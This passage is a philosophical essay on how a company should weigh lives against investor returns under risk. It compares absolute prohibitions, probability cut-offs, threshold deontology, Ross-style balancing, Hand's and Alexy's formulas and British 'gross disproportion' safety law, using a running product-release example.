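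Jackson and Smith's example is a skier who threatens several people's lives, perhaps intentionally. If it is always wrong to kill someone who threatens others by accident, a rescuer with a gun needs to be sure enough that the skier means it before shooting. With two such skiers, the rescuer could be sure enough that each one means it, but not that both do. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, retells the argument with a doctor who has to treat two patients. The risk of harming each patient is below the limit, but the risk of harming at least one of them is above it. So the doctor ought to treat each patient but ought not to treat both. Jackson and Smith called this an "especially implausible kind of moral dilemma".

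Huemer extended the argument from absolute prohibitions to any theory that ranks one consideration above every quantity of another. He relies on the principle that if one act is right whether or not a person does a second, and the second is right whether or not they do the first, then doing both is right. He calls this "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The principle doesn't apply when the rightness of one act depends on whether the person does the other. If a bomb technician can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but would set it off by cutting both, then cutting the red wire is right only if she leaves the blue one alone. The ten releases do not interact like this, so the principle applies to them and the cut-off rule violates it.

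The problem also arises in practice, in criminal courts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Courts could never convict anyone if they had to be certain of guilt, but if they accept anything less, everyone who sets up the system knows that over enough trials it will almost certainly convict some innocent people.

A company could also manipulate a cut-off by dividing a launch with a 1 in 500 risk into four regional launches at 1 in 2,000 each. It might not even need to divide the launch if it listed the possible causes of harm separately. Martin Smith imagines a pile of 10 million pills, ten of them poisoned, and a rule that lets people ignore any risk below 1 in 5 million. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is 1 in 10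 million, so someone who lists the ten pills separately can ignore them all. In the release example, an engineer could do the same with a list of ten possible faults.

### Narrowing the ban

Some defenders of absolute prohibitions try to narrow them, for example by banning only acts that the agent *knows* to be of the forbidden kind. Yoaav Isaacs explored a knowledge-based approach in 2014, though *Duty And Doubt* notes that even he does not endorse it. Such a ban would do little to protect the public from companies, because managers like those in the release example believe that there won't be an accident. The inconsistency also returns once the numbers are large enough, because the legislature knows that some defendants will be innocent even though no jury knows that the defendant in front of it is.

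A ban on *intended* harm has the same weakness here, because nobody at the company is trying to cause an accident.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch suggest applying the cut-off to each person separately. They argue that only individuals have rights, so a doctor who keeps each patient's risk below the cut-off has wronged nobody, however many patients there are. This works if the ten releases endanger ten different groups. But Lee-Stronach points out that one patient may need three treatments that are each safe enough alone but too risky together. A company whose products all reach the same 300 million people has the same problem.

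Huemer gives a case that poses a bigger problem for this view. A soldier can end a just war in either of two ways, each of which would save many more lives than it costs. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is a 10% risk to any one person, he may not shoot the man but may destroy the city. In the release example, a product certain to kill 100 people, chosen at random from the 300 million, would impose the same 1 in 3 million risk on each person as the early release does. A rule based only on each person's risk would treat the two products the same.

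### Judging plans instead of acts

Perhaps the mistake is to judge the releases one at a time. Patrick Hawley proposes that agents first eliminate every option that carries too much risk overall, and then choose the best of what remains. The company would treat its ten releases as a single plan with a 1 in 200 risk, find that too high, and make fewer releases. Since each carries a 1 in 2,000 risk, it could make two and stay just within the limit, but not three.

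Lee-Stronach objects that Hawley's procedure sometimes eliminates every option. He imagines a doctor with thirty patients, each 90% likely to respond well to drug A and 10% likely to respond well to drug B, where the wrong drug does harm. The chance that A suits all thirty is about 4%, so giving everyone A will almost certainly harm somebody, and every plan that uses B is worse. The procedure therefore eliminates all the plans, although giving everyone A is plainly the best the doctor can do. The objection matters less for a company with ten products to sell, since it can usually decline to sell some of them.

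Huemer's objections are more of a problem. If a plan covers everything an agent ever does, a juror who once convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent needs stronger evidence to convict in the next trial than a first-time juror does. Likewise, a company with eight past releases would have to meet a stricter safety standard for its ninth than a newcomer releasing an identical product. The company could also set up a new subsidiary for each product so that its earlier risks no longer counted. If the plan covers other people's acts too, whether a company may release a product depends on how many risks its competitors have already taken.

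I think the reply works as a proposal for regulation, but not as a rule that a company can apply to itself. A regulator could set a limit on the total risk from a whole industry over ten years and divide it among the companies, which would address the problems with both subsidiaries and competitors. But the prohibition gives no basis for choosing that limit, or for choosing ten years over twenty.

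### Putting a ceiling on what money can count for

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) answer the critics with orthodox expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Lee-Stronach's thesis illustrates the approach with lives and headaches. Each further headache cured adds less value than the one before, so the total approaches a ceiling without reaching it. If saving a life is worth 10 units and the ceiling for headaches is also 10, no number of headaches outweighs a life. But a 1% chance of saving a life is worth only 0.1 units, and curing enough headaches can outweigh that.

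In the release example, the ceiling might mean that no return to investors, however large, is worth as much as one life. Releasing now adds 90 expected deaths, so the company must wait, whatever the delay costs. It must also do any further safety work that would avoid at least one expected death. Once the chance of an accident falls below 1 in 100,000, less than one expected death remains, and a large enough return can justify the release. The ceiling therefore lets the company stop its safety work at some point, which the least-risk rule never does.

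The ten releases are a problem for a ceiling too. Suppose each adds half an expected death and earns returns worth 0.9 of a life. Each is worth doing when judged alone, but together they add five expected deaths, and the ceiling keeps their combined returns below the value of one life. Lee-Stronach recognises this problem. In his example, a donor who gives to a headache charity in instalments does more good than one who gives the same sum at once, if each instalment is valued from the bottom of the curve. He sketches a way to decide when to judge acts together, but the ceiling itself does not provide one. Martin Smith separately objects that a ceiling gives different weight to different people's wellbeing. The last investor's loss would count for less than the first's only because other investors had lost money too.

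Smith's own solution is to let people ignore a possible outcome if it would be abnormal, meaning that it would need special explanation, and not merely because it is improbable. If a sober driver in a sound car kills someone on a short trip, something unusual must have happened, but if someone dies after taking a pill from a pile that contains poisoned ones, the death needs no special explanation. Treating each pill as a separate outcome doesn't make the risk negligible, because picking any one of them would be just as normal. On this view, a company could not ignore a known fault that causes an accident once in 1,000 uses, but it might ignore an accident that would require several sound safeguards to fail at once.

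This makes the advice about the ten releases consistent, because considering ten abnormal accidents together doesn't make any of them normal. But the number of releases then stops mattering. A company could make so many that an accident became likely, and still ignore the possibility each time.

So an absolute ranking of life above money can be coherent under risk. The versions that avoid paralysis let money count against small enough chances of death, and they still need someone to decide which acts to assess together.

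### Why a company might adopt a fixed ranking anyway

A company could accept all these objections and still want a fixed rule, because without one its managers would weigh safety against investors' interests. Managers often own shares, and they hear from investors far more than from the people their products endanger. They can reach a convenient answer without lying, simply by preferring the more hopeful of two estimates.

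Suppose the managers in the release example believe that an accident is a tenth as likely as it really is, both now and after the delay. If they weigh money against lives, avoiding each expected death seems to cost about $440 million instead of $44 million, so waiting seems too expensive. Under a cut-off of 1 in 5,000, they would release now, because they put the risk at 1 in 10,000. The least-risk rule is the hardest of the three to follow, but their optimism doesn't change its result, because waiting is still the safer option.

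Lee-Stronach gives a related reason for using a cut-off. People have limited time and weigh evidence imperfectly, so they may protect lives better by following a rule than by calculating afresh each time. He would set the cut-off wherever following it best serves the higher-ranked value, given the stakes, the quality of the information and the decision-maker's abilities. Keating agrees that people reason badly about very small chances of grave harm. But this is a stronger reason to have someone set the cut-off in advance, preferably someone with no stake in the release, than to choose any particular cut-off.

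Directors could always rank safety first without believing that a life is worth infinitely more than money. Lee-Stronach distinguishes between one consideration outweighing another and one *excluding* another from the decision. Directors could agree that investors' losses matter and still leave them out when they decide about safety, much as OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission on safety and security questions. The rule would still have to specify when it applies, since almost every business decision affects safety a little.

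Leaving money out also makes the decision easier to check. An auditor can ask whether the managers had a safer option and whether the cost of delay appeared in their reasons, without having to put a price on a life. A risk cut-off is harder to check, because if a product goes on sale and nothing happens, nobody can tell from that whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

The people at risk have a further reason to want a fixed ranking. Keating cites Rawls's complaint that under utilitarianism, even the wrongness of slavery depends on "actuarial calculations", which could come out in slavery's favor. He also cites T. M. Scanlon's example of a television technician trapped in agony under a fallen transmission tower. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers, but adding up their small pleasures seems the wrong way to decide whether to help him. The $4 billion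 in the release example could likewise be $100 for each of 40 million savers. No saver would miss it much, but the total looks large in a board paper, and nobody at the meeting represents the people who might die.

The patients in the mission version may also have no one representing them when the decision is made. A fixed rule against imposing risk protects the 300 million people exposed to the product but lets 2,000 patients die, and distrust of self-interested managers is a poor reason to give those patients. But an early release also makes money for the investors in that version, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether managers who argued for it were motivated by the patients or the money.

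## Permitting endangerment only when enough is at stake

If safety always came first, the company in the mission version would have to wait whether the disease killed 2,000 or 2 million patients that year. Threshold deontology forbids endangering people unless doing so would prevent a great enough harm. Philosophers developed the view for cases of torture and murder. To use it, a company needs to know how high the threshold is and which benefits count towards it.

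### Moore's threshold

The best-known version comes from the legal philosopher Michael Moore. His *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989) examined an Israeli commission's report that had largely defended the interrogation methods of the country's security service. As Larry Alexander summarises Moore's position in a critique, *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), nobody may torture or kill an innocent person to save two or three others from the same fate. But if enough people are at risk, doing so becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory.

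The view appeals to people who reject both simpler alternatives. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, may have to allow the torture of one innocent person to save two. Absolutists must forbid it even when a hidden nuclear device will otherwise kill a million people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), many people think this prohibition is enough to discredit absolutism.

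Moore set his threshold very high. He says that almost none, and perhaps none, of an interrogator's real decisions would reach it, in a passage that Cook (2017) quotes in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*. Moore compares the threshold to a dam, an image he credits to the philosopher Joseph Raz. Water can rise a long way behind a dam before any spills over, and the harm that an act would prevent can likewise grow a great deal without making the act permissible.

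In *Deontology*, Piers Rawling describes the same disagreement in terms of reasons. Absolutists hold that the reason not to kill an innocent person is infinitely strong. Threshold deontologists hold that its strength is finite but can still be greater than the value of the life alone would explain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of threshold for how much must be at stake to justify a wrong. The threshold can be fixed, so that it is the same for every wrong, or sliding, so that it rises with the seriousness of the wrong. With a sliding threshold, it takes much more to justify stepping on a baby than stepping on a snail. Companies need a sliding threshold because their products carry very different amounts of risk. A fixed threshold high enough to block a product expected to kill 10,000 people would also block one expected to kill a single person.

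### Threshold functions

The legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, propose using mathematical threshold functions to decide when an act or a legal rule may infringe a moral constraint. They want to correct the moral flaws of economic analysis without losing its precision. A simple function for the release example might allow an early release only if

lives saved > constant + (multiple × added expected deaths).

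The constant is the minimum that must be at stake before the company may endanger anyone, and the multiple raises that threshold as the harm grows. In the mission version, releasing now saves 2,000 patients and adds 90 expected deaths.

| Constant | Multiple | Threshold (lives saved) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 (fixed threshold) | 1,000 | Release now |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 + 900 = 1,900 | Release now |
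| 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 + 1,800 = 2,800 | Wait |
| 0 | 20 | 1,800 | Release now |
| 0 | 50 | 4,500 | Wait |

With a constant of 1,000, the decision changes at a multiple of about 11. With no constant, it changes at about 22.

The constant disadvantages small companies. Suppose a treatment would save 200 patients during the year and add 9 expected deaths, the same proportions as in the mission version. With a multiple of 10, the threshold is 1,000 + 90 = 1,090, so the company must wait. If a larger company decided on ten such treatments together, it would save 2,000 patients against a threshold of 1,000 + 900 = 1,900 and could release them all. A company can therefore get around the constant by combining its decisions, just as it can get around a probability cut-off by splitting them up.

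Dropping the constant solves this problem and also fits how people judge such cases. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues describe experiments about a man who can save people from a terrorist attack only by a plan that kills bystanders. When the plan killed 99 people to save 100, most participants were confident that he should not carry it out. When it killed one to save two, they were about evenly split, and when it killed one to save 100, most were confident that he should go ahead. The first two plans each save one more person than they kill, so participants were not judging by the difference alone. In a second study, participants gave nearly identical answers about killing 1 to save 2, 10 to save 20 and 100 to save 200. Nelkin and colleagues think that judging by the ratio may well be rational, because killing 100 to save 200 seems equivalent to a series of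 choices to kill one and save two.

But without a constant, the rule is barely a threshold. With a multiple of 20, the company counts each death it causes as 20 deaths and chooses the option with the lower total, which is a form of balancing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a sliding threshold may always give the same answers as a version of consequentialism that puts extra weight on what the agent does. I think a company should accept this and drop the constant, because a rule it can evade by combining decisions will not protect anyone for long.

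### Whether investors' gains can count

A threshold function must also specify which benefits count, which Zamir and Medina treat as a separate question from the size of the threshold. On Moore's view, as Alexander describes it, preventing something horrible is a stronger reason to lift a prohibition than making people very well off. Most investment returns only make people better off, so on this view they are a weaker reason to permit endangerment.

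Some philosophers would exclude such gains completely. On their view, only another person's claim of similar seriousness can justify killing someone. A saver who stands to lose $100 has no such claim, even if 40 million savers would each lose that much. The company in the ordinary release example would then have to wait, whatever the constant and the multiple were, because its $4 billion would not count.

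This argument must allow that losses to different people sometimes add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if they never did, five deaths would be no worse than one, and there would be no reason to divert the tram towards the one man. The argument's defender must therefore say that deaths add up with other deaths, and perhaps with severe injuries, but not with losses of $100. That seems right to me, though it requires a line between losses that are serious enough to count and those that are not.

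Some investors' losses may be on the serious side of that line. Suppose the $4 billion belongs to 20,000 pensioners, who would each lose their whole retirement savings of $200,000. Some would lose their homes, and others would go without medical care. If a stranger's ruin can count towards a threshold, it would be odd to ignore the same ruin because the person is an investor. So investors' losses can sometimes count, though most don't, because each person loses too little.

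Even so, the pensioners would probably not change the decision. With a constant of 1,000 and a multiple of 10, the threshold is 1,900 lives. The pensioners' losses would reach it only if each pensioner's ruin counted for almost a tenth of a death. A government or a pension insurer could also restore the pensions after a delay, in which case endangering the public would not be the only way to rescue the pensioners. Thomas Nagel, whom Cook quotes, would allow the deliberate killing of an innocent person only if it were "the only way to prevent some very large evil".

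A company that defends its conduct by pointing to pensioners should also have to show how much they would lose. A pension fund usually holds shares in many companies. If a fund has 2% of its money in this one, a member with $200,000 in the fund would lose at most $4,000 if the company failed.

### Cures and reckless rivals

Lives saved by a cure clearly count towards a threshold for permitting endangerment, since the patients stand to lose as much as the people who would die in an accident. The company's mission does not strengthen the case for releasing the cure, so a company that finds one by chance has as strong a case as one founded to find it. More pleasant office work does not count towards the threshold, however sincerely a company's founders believe in that mission.

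Even a benefit that saves lives may not count if the company gets it by using people without their consent. Alexander has argued elsewhere that people who impose risks should discount a benefit for the chance that it will come from such use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that on this view such benefits cannot count at all, however good they are. Suppose the managers argue that an early release will make later versions safer because engineers will learn from the first users' injuries. If those users never agreed to be test subjects, the company would be using their bodies to get that information and could not count the lives it saved.

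A company may also want to release early to stop a more reckless rival from taking the lead. This can count too, because the rival's product might kill people. Suppose the rival's product has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people, which is 1,000 expected deaths. An early release that was certain to keep that product off the market would save 1,000 expected lives, which is still below the threshold of 1,900. If it had only a 1 in 5 chance of doing so, it would save 200.

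The argument is much stronger if the possible disaster is larger. Suppose the rival's accident would kill all 300 million people exposed to its product. If the accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected death toll is 300,000. An early release with only a 1% chance of preventing the rival's launch would save 3,000 lives in expectation, enough to pass even the threshold of 2,800. If managers may justify a release by multiplying probabilities by deaths, a company that can describe a large enough disaster can justify almost any release.

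Nagel would not let them, because he thinks people should respect absolute prohibitions unless the case for breaking them is both overpoweringly weighty and "extremely certain". The case in the mission version might meet the second condition, because the patients will certainly die if the company waits, but a case based on a guess about what a rival will do next year would not.

Nelkin and colleagues found a similar attitude in their experiments. When a rescue was certain, participants' answers hardly changed if the plan had a 1% chance of killing 100 people instead of being certain to kill one. They cared much more about uncertainty in the rescue itself. They generally favoured sacrificing four people to save five for certain, but opposed sacrificing four for a 1% chance of saving 500, although the expected number of lives saved was the same. This may be because people prefer sure gains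 to risky ones, or because the duty to save people leaves more room for choice than the duty not to kill them.

In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Sergio Tenenbaum gives a theoretical reason for not multiplying a benefit by its probability. He argues that someone who cannot know that an act is in their power has different acts to choose from, so their choice is not just a risk-weighted version of a choice under certainty. A company with a working treatment knows that it can treat its patients, but it knows only that it can try to stop its rival, and trying may be much harder to justify when it puts other people at risk.

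None of this settles how much managers should discount an uncertain benefit. Ignoring benefits below a fixed probability would bring back the inconsistencies of probability cut-offs. A simpler safeguard would be to require evidence about the rival from someone outside the company, because managers who want to release early have a motive to believe that their rivals are reckless.

### Whether every threshold is arbitrary

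The verdict in the mission version depends on whether the multiple is 10 or 20, and nothing so far shows which is correct. Anthony Ellis argues in *Deontology and the Arbitrary* that nothing could. He imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless he murders someone. Most threshold deontologists would say that he must refuse if there is one hostage but may commit the murder if there are 400. Somewhere in between, the murder changes from wrong to right. But nobody can give a reason for choosing one number over the next, and the difference between right and wrong should not be arbitrary.

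One reply Ellis considers is that a wise person can judge where the threshold lies. He answers that such a judgement must be based on something, and nobody has explained how to weigh the wrongness of murder against the number of people saved. Another reply is that there is a correct number but nobody knows it. Ellis finds this hard to believe. Someone might coherently think that a foetus becomes a person at a precise but unknown moment, because there could be facts about being a person that nobody understands. But if the threshold were 27 lives, it is hard to see what undiscovered fact about saving 27 people could explain why.

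The most popular reply is that the threshold is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are clearly bald. Ellis accepts that wrongness might fade gradually in the same way, but he thinks saying that the wrongness fades between 50 and 60 lives is just as arbitrary as picking 56. With colours, people's shared judgements settle roughly where red turns into orange. In morality, he says, agreement can't settle the question, because a person has to be able to judge that their whole society is wrong.

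Cook disagrees and would set thresholds by a democratic appeal to common-sense intuitions. Ellis's point about mistaken societies is a serious problem for this proposal. The experiments raise another problem, because people's answers depend on how the question is put. Nelkin and colleagues found that people were more willing to act in a concrete story about shooting down a missile than in an abstract version with the same numbers. A company that surveyed the public could get a higher or lower threshold by changing the story.

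Ellis's own solution suits companies better. He compares moral thresholds with speed limits. There is no precise point at which an emergency justifies speeding, but people know what to consider, because speed limits exist to prevent death and injury, and rushing someone to hospital serves the same purpose. Lawmakers can use a law's aim to find a reasonable range and then choose an arbitrary point within it. Ellis suggests thinking of moral requirements in the same way, as a continuation of the law.

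A company's safety policy is much like a law. Its directors write it in advance to reduce deaths, and in the mission version both sides of the comparison are deaths, so they can defend a reasonable range and pick a figure within it, as legislators do. This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it settles the mission version only if the range is narrow. With a constant of 1,000, any range that includes 11 contains some multiples that allow the release and others that forbid it.

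### One life short

With a threshold, whether the company may release can also depend on a single life. With a constant of 1,000 and a multiple of 20, the company must wait if releasing now would save 2,800 patients, but may release if it would save 2,801.

Rawling's description of the disagreement suggests a reply. If the reason not to kill has a finite strength, then the reasons on each side are almost equal near the threshold. One more life tips the decision, as one more gram can tip a pair of scales, and a company that decides such a close case wrongly has made only a small mistake. In a passage that Ellis quotes, Robert Nozick says that he had imagined a sudden change rather than a smooth one, like those described by the mathematics of discontinuous change.

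The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stranger consequence that Alexander found. Suppose the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold for killing an innocent person to save them. It may then be permissible to put one more person in danger, because this would reach the threshold and everyone in danger could be saved. The managers in the mission version could do something similar. With the threshold at 2,800, they are 801 patients short of being allowed to release the new treatment. If they withdrew an older drug that was keeping 900 other people alive, those people would need the new treatment too, and the total would rise to 2,900.

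Cook maintains that threshold deontologists can explain such results away. For a company, the obvious solution is to exclude any danger it created in order to reach the threshold. The 900 people would then not count, and the company would have to keep supplying the older drug. This deals with deliberate manipulation, but it is less clear whether to count patients who came to depend on the company by accident, for example because its success drove other treatments off the market.

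### Whether this is still deontology

Saul Smilansky raised a different objection in 2003. He agreed that it might be right to punish an innocent person if that were the only way to stop terrorists from destroying a city. But he thought that anyone who did so would be acting out of concern for consequences, not as a deontologist. In his view, threshold deontologists are really pluralists, who sometimes follow prohibitions and sometimes decide by consequences.

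Cook replies that prohibitions still come first in three ways. First, they have far more weight than consequences, so exceptions are rare. Second, the height of each threshold depends on how serious the prohibition is, which has to be settled before asking what could override it. Third, breaking a prohibition remains wrong in one respect even when doing so is right overall.

Cook accepts that the first of these replies works only if thresholds are high. He takes Nagel's example of killing one person to save fifty as a ratio of about 50 to 1, and thinks that someone who set the threshold closer to 80 to 20 would have trouble calling their view deontology. This need for high thresholds does not fit well with his plan to set them by common-sense intuition, because participants in the experiments were already evenly split at two lives for one. If those answers are typical, a democratic threshold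 might be too low for the view to count as deontology by Cook's own standard.

Under Nagel's ratio, the company would have to wait in the mission version. But Nagel was writing about deliberate killing, and a sliding threshold could reasonably be lower for an accident the company is trying to avoid.

Cook also holds that consequences have no moral force until they pass the threshold. If the threshold is 2,800, a company that waited and let 2,800 patients die would have done nothing wrong in any respect, but waiting would be wrong if 2,801 would die. Cook says letting people die is blameless just below the threshold because the theory is deontological at its core, but that explains little. A company that accepted Rawling's finite reasons could say instead that the patients' deaths always counted against waiting, but not enough below the threshold.

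If breaking a prohibition is still wrong in one respect, as in Cook's third reply, the person who breaks it may owe something afterwards. Philosophers call this a moral remainder, and Cook gives regret and reparations as examples. A company that rightly released its treatment early would therefore owe compensation to the victims' families if the accident happened. At $1 million for each of 100,000 deaths, it would owe $100 billion, 25 times what the delay would have cost its investors. A company that could not pay such a sum, or insure against it, would be risking harm that it could not compensate.

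## Weighing safety against returns

A threshold that is only a multiple, with no constant, already balances one duty against another. The classic account of balancing is the British philosopher W. D. Ross's, in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He held that people have several basic duties, including duties to keep promises, to avoid injuring others and to do good, and that none of them always outranks the rest. Quoting Aristotle's line "The decision rests with perception," Ross argued that when two duties conflict, a person has to study the situation and judge which is more pressing.

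Ross did think that some duties usually weigh more than others. Like Foot after him, he held that the duty not to injure people is normally stricter than the duty to help them. But he also gave promises extra weight. If keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, Ross thought that one should keep the promise, and that only a much bigger difference could justify breaking it. Investors can appeal to this example. If the company waits, they lose $4 billion and the company also breaks its word, which matters apart from the money. But Ross also thought that a person may break a trivial appointment with a friend to prevent a serious accident. The release example falls between his two cases, because the promise is far from trivial and the accident will probably not happen.

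Conscientious managers already decide in roughly this way, and directors of public benefit corporations have a legal duty to do something similar. But two honest managers can weigh the same facts and disagree, and neither can show the other where the mistake is. An American judge and a German legal philosopher each tried to make the weighing more exact.

### The formulas of Hand and Alexy

Learned Hand set out his formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and it sank. The court had to decide whether the owner had been careless to leave it unattended. Hand's answer used three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury if it happens (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

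B < P × L.

In the release example, the precaution is the delay, so B is $4 billion. Waiting lowers the chance of an accident without removing it, so P should be the reduction in that chance, 9 in 10,000. L is 100,000 deaths, and someone must assign them a dollar value before using the formula to compare them with the $4 billion.

American regulators put a dollar value on safety using the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* (Viscusi 2015) gives the example of 10,000 people who each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, so that one of them can be expected to die. If each would pay $900 to remove the risk, together they would pay $9 million to avoid one death. Economists usually estimate the figure from the extra pay that workers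 get for dangerous jobs.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated for analyses with a base year of 2025, gives a value of $14.2 million. At that value, L is $1.42 trillion and P × L is about $1.28 billion, or $14.2 million for each of 90 expected deaths. The delay costs about three times as much, so by Hand's formula the company would not be negligent if it released now. For each of the 300 million people exposed, waiting costs investors $13.33 and removes a risk that the average person would pay $4.26 to avoid.

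Robert Alexy's weight formula needs no prices. He developed it to explain how courts balance constitutional rights, and it compares two principles, i and j:

Wᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) ÷ (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

I is how seriously a decision would interfere with each principle. W with a single subscript is the principle's abstract weight, meaning its importance apart from the case at hand. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. Wᵢⱼ is the resulting weight of the first principle relative to the second in this case. The first principle takes precedence if Wᵢⱼ is above 1, the second if it is below 1, and they tie if it is exactly 1. Alexy scores interference as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and reliability as 1, ½ or ¼. One of his examples is a German ruling on health warnings for tobacco packets. The warnings interfered only lightly with the manufacturers' freedom to do business,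 while the danger to health was serious, so the manufacturers' side had a quarter of the weight of the health side.

Suppose safety has an abstract weight of 4 and the obligation to investors a weight of 2. Suppose also that the investors' loss is serious and the estimates are sound, so R is 1 on both sides. If 90 expected deaths count as a serious interference with safety, the result is (4 × 4 × 1) ÷ (4 × 2 × 1) = 2, and the company should wait. If the interference is described instead as an extra risk of 3 in 10 million to each person, it looks light. The result is then (1 × 4 × 1) ÷ (4 × 2 × 1) = ½, and the company should release. The formula shows that the disagreement is about how serious the interference with safety is, but it does not resolve it. It is also coarse, because a loss of $4 billion and a loss of $40 billion could both score 4.

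### Gross disproportion

British law deliberately gives safety more weight than cost, unlike Hand's formula, which weighs a dollar of each equally. Employers in Britain must reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". To explain that phrase, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, quotes a court judgment. Under the judgment, an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may leave the risk alone only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

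UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, expresses this as a ratio. A company divides the cost of a safety measure by its benefits and may skip the measure only if the result exceeds a "disproportion factor". In the release example, $4 billion divided by $1.28 billion is about 3.1, so the company may release now if the factor is 2 but must wait if it is 4.

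The law does not set the factor. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), nuclear practice has been to use 10 for an installation at the regulator's basic safety level, the minimum a new plant should meet, and 1 for an installation that meets the regulator's safety objective. At a factor of 10, the company in the release example would have to accept any delay costing less than about $12.8 billion.

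There are two reasons to use a factor above 1. The first is moral. If harming people is harder to justify than failing to benefit them, a death that the company causes should count for more than the sum people would pay to avoid it. The second is caution, since companies can easily underestimate a risk or overestimate the cost of reducing it. This reason should weaken as the evidence improves. In the release example the estimates are sound, so only the moral reason remains, and the company has to believe that it justifies a factor of more than 3.1. Ross's point about promises complicates this, because the factor adds weight to only one side. If breaking a promise to investors is worse than costing them money, the $4 billion should count for more as well.

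Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, in a Supreme Court case that the law firm Burges Salmon identifies as *Quantum v Baker*. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wants the government to replace it with a test of what is "proportionate", considering the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people affected, the cost, and whether a precaution would prevent a desirable activity. A board could read that list and still not know whether $4 billion is too much to spend to prevent 90 expected deaths. Ross's method has the same problem. The government has accepted all the taskforce's recommendations and expects to finish the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. But an assessment by the Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations (Wangmo,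 2026, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*).

### What goes on the scales

The result also depends on what counts as a cost. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* lets a company include business losses from a shutdown needed to install a safety measure, but only losses that it cannot recover. In the release example, if $3 billion of the $4 billion is revenue that the company would simply earn a year later, waiting costs only $1 billion. That is less than $1.28 billion, so waiting is justified even under Hand's formula. A company also cannot cite its own lack of money, because HSE does not treat the ability to afford a measure as part of the measure's cost.

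The checklist also excludes costs to anyone but the company. Applied literally to the mission version, this rule would leave out the 2,000 patients who die during the delay. If a board counts their deaths at $14.2 million each, waiting costs $28.4 billion in lives and $4 billion in returns, together about 25 times the benefit. Without the deaths, the cost is 3.1 times the benefit. A board that waits unless the cost exceeds 10 times the benefit would therefore release the treatment if it counted the deaths and wait if it didn't.

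HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains the narrow rule with the example of a railway that might raise its fares to pay for safety. Some passengers may then switch to driving, which is more dangerous, but the railway does not have to consider them, because it does not control and cannot predict how people will travel. HSE thinks the government may properly consider such effects. The taskforce similarly complains that nuclear regulators deciding on a single plant cannot consider the pollution from the gas that the country burns while it waits. The railway's excuse does not fit the mission version, though, because the managers know how many patients will die and that the treatment would save them.

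### A ceiling with weighing beneath it

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions, from highest to lowest. HSE would rule out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, unless there were exceptional reasons to allow them. Companies must keep reducing tolerable risks until the cost of doing so becomes grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE does not usually press companies to reduce broadly acceptable risks further.

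| Risk | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Death of any individual | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |

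HSE combined a fixed limit on risk with weighing because it found each inadequate alone. Fixed limits encourage regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, at great expense. Weighing sets no limit on risk, so a big enough profit could justify any danger. HSE also considered requiring the best available technology everywhere, but objected that furniture factories would then have to be as clean as factories that make medicines.

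The combination also makes the change at the limit less abrupt than a simple cut-off does. If the disproportion factor is 10 just under the ceiling and falls gradually towards 1 as the risk falls, a company gains little by slightly lowering its risk estimate to get under the ceiling. It can still gain by dividing its operations among several sites, because HSE assesses all the plants that a company runs at one location as a single activity, while ten units on ten sites would count separately.

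If the accident in the release example could happen only in the first year, the two kinds of limit give opposite results. Releasing now gives the average person a 1 in 3 million risk of death, which is broadly acceptable and about half the yearly risk of dying in a gas accident in Britain in the late 1990s. But the chance of an accident that kills at least 50 people is 1 in 1,000, five times the limit for a single event. By that limit, releasing now is intolerable, so the $4 billion is not weighed against the risk.

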